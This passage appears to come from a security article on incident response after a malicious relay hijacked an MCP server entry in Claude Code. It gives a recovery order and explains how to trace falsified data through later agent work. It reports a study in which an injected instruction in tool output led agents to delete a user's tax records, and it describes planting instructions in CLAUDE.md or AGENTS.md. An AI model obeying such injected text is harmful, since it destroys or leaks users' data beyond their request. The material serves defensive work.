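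The decoy detects an intruder only if they use it. Mitiga's relay would not have triggered it, because the attacker knew which entry he wanted and changed its URL. An intruder who copies the tokens from the file without contacting any server also goes unnoticed, and a careful one may wonder why "vault" is switched off. An alert is good evidence of an intruder, but someone could change the real entries without triggering one.

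Zeltser's sample program also follows the older protocol. It raises an alert for the `initialize` handshake but not for `server/discover`, which newer clients can send instead. Anyone who copies the program should add an alert for that request.

### The order of recovery

When Ana's company finds the relay, the obvious reaction is to replace her token. The new token has to wait until nothing on the laptop can restore the relay's URL. A safe order is:

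1. Isolate the machine. The company disconnects the laptop from all networks but leaves it switched on, so that the relay can't forward anything and the evidence in memory survives.
2. Preserve the evidence. An investigator copies the configuration files with their modification times, the hooks, the lists of running programs and open ports, and the client's records. Nobody starts Claude Code to help with this, because starting it would run the hook again.
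3. Remove whatever rewrites the configuration. In Mitiga's chain this means the npm package and the hook, but the investigator also checks the other trusted projects, the shell startup file and the programs that start at login. Reinstalling the laptop is safer, since the attacker could have hidden something elsewhere.
4. Restore the entries and approvals from the company's baseline. A backup of Ana's home directory may already contain the false URL. The client then starts twice without a token, and if the URL changes back, the previous step isn't complete.
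5. Revoke the old tokens and issue new ones from a clean machine. This includes the refresh token and other secrets that the attacker could read, such as the backup key in Ana's notes entry.
6. Review what the attacker did between the first edit and the revocation.

This order has a drawback, because isolating the laptop doesn't stop an attacker who has already copied the token. If he is using it, the company should revoke it at once from another machine. Revoking it early does no harm as long as Ana doesn't sign in again on the infected laptop. The new token still has to wait for the fourth step.

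The investigator saves the ticket company's log before it expires and compares it with the client's record. He looks for tickets that Ana didn't open, replies she didn't write, and any new access keys or connected applications, which could let the attacker return without her token. If the hook came from a shared repository, he should repeat this review for everyone who opened that project.

### False data in later work

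Removing a false server doesn't correct the data it has already given the agent. Suppose the relay changed a customer's bank account number in ticket 4182, and Ana's agent copied the altered number into a payment list and a note. The list and the note will still contain the wrong number after the laptop is clean.

The investigator lists every result that came from the false server, fetches the same data from the genuine one on a clean machine, and compares the two. Some tickets will have changed for ordinary reasons, so he also needs their history. He then traces each false value into the files, messages and code the agent produced afterwards. If the client saved the calls but not the results, everything from those conversations is suspect. Ana should also start new conversations, because resuming an old one gives the model the false data again.

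After an attack with an imitation server, the investigator also looks for actions that never took place, such as unsent replies to customers, and somebody has to send those replies.

The returned data may also have contained instructions. Yao and colleagues tested this with an agent whose user asked it to list some notes and delete one called "old draft". The list ended with an instruction to delete the tax records as well. Four low-cost models deleted the tax records in 479 of 960 runs, while a fifth never did. The agents ran on development kits that require no approval by default, so a client with approval prompts would probably prevent more of these deletions.

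The review therefore has to cover Ana's other servers. A false ticket could have led her agent to delete a note or send it to someone through a genuine tool, and the call would look normal in both logs. It could also have led the agent to write an instruction into `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the agent would treat as the team's own rule in later sessions. The investigator should compare these files with their versions from before the attack and warn any colleague who has received a changed version.
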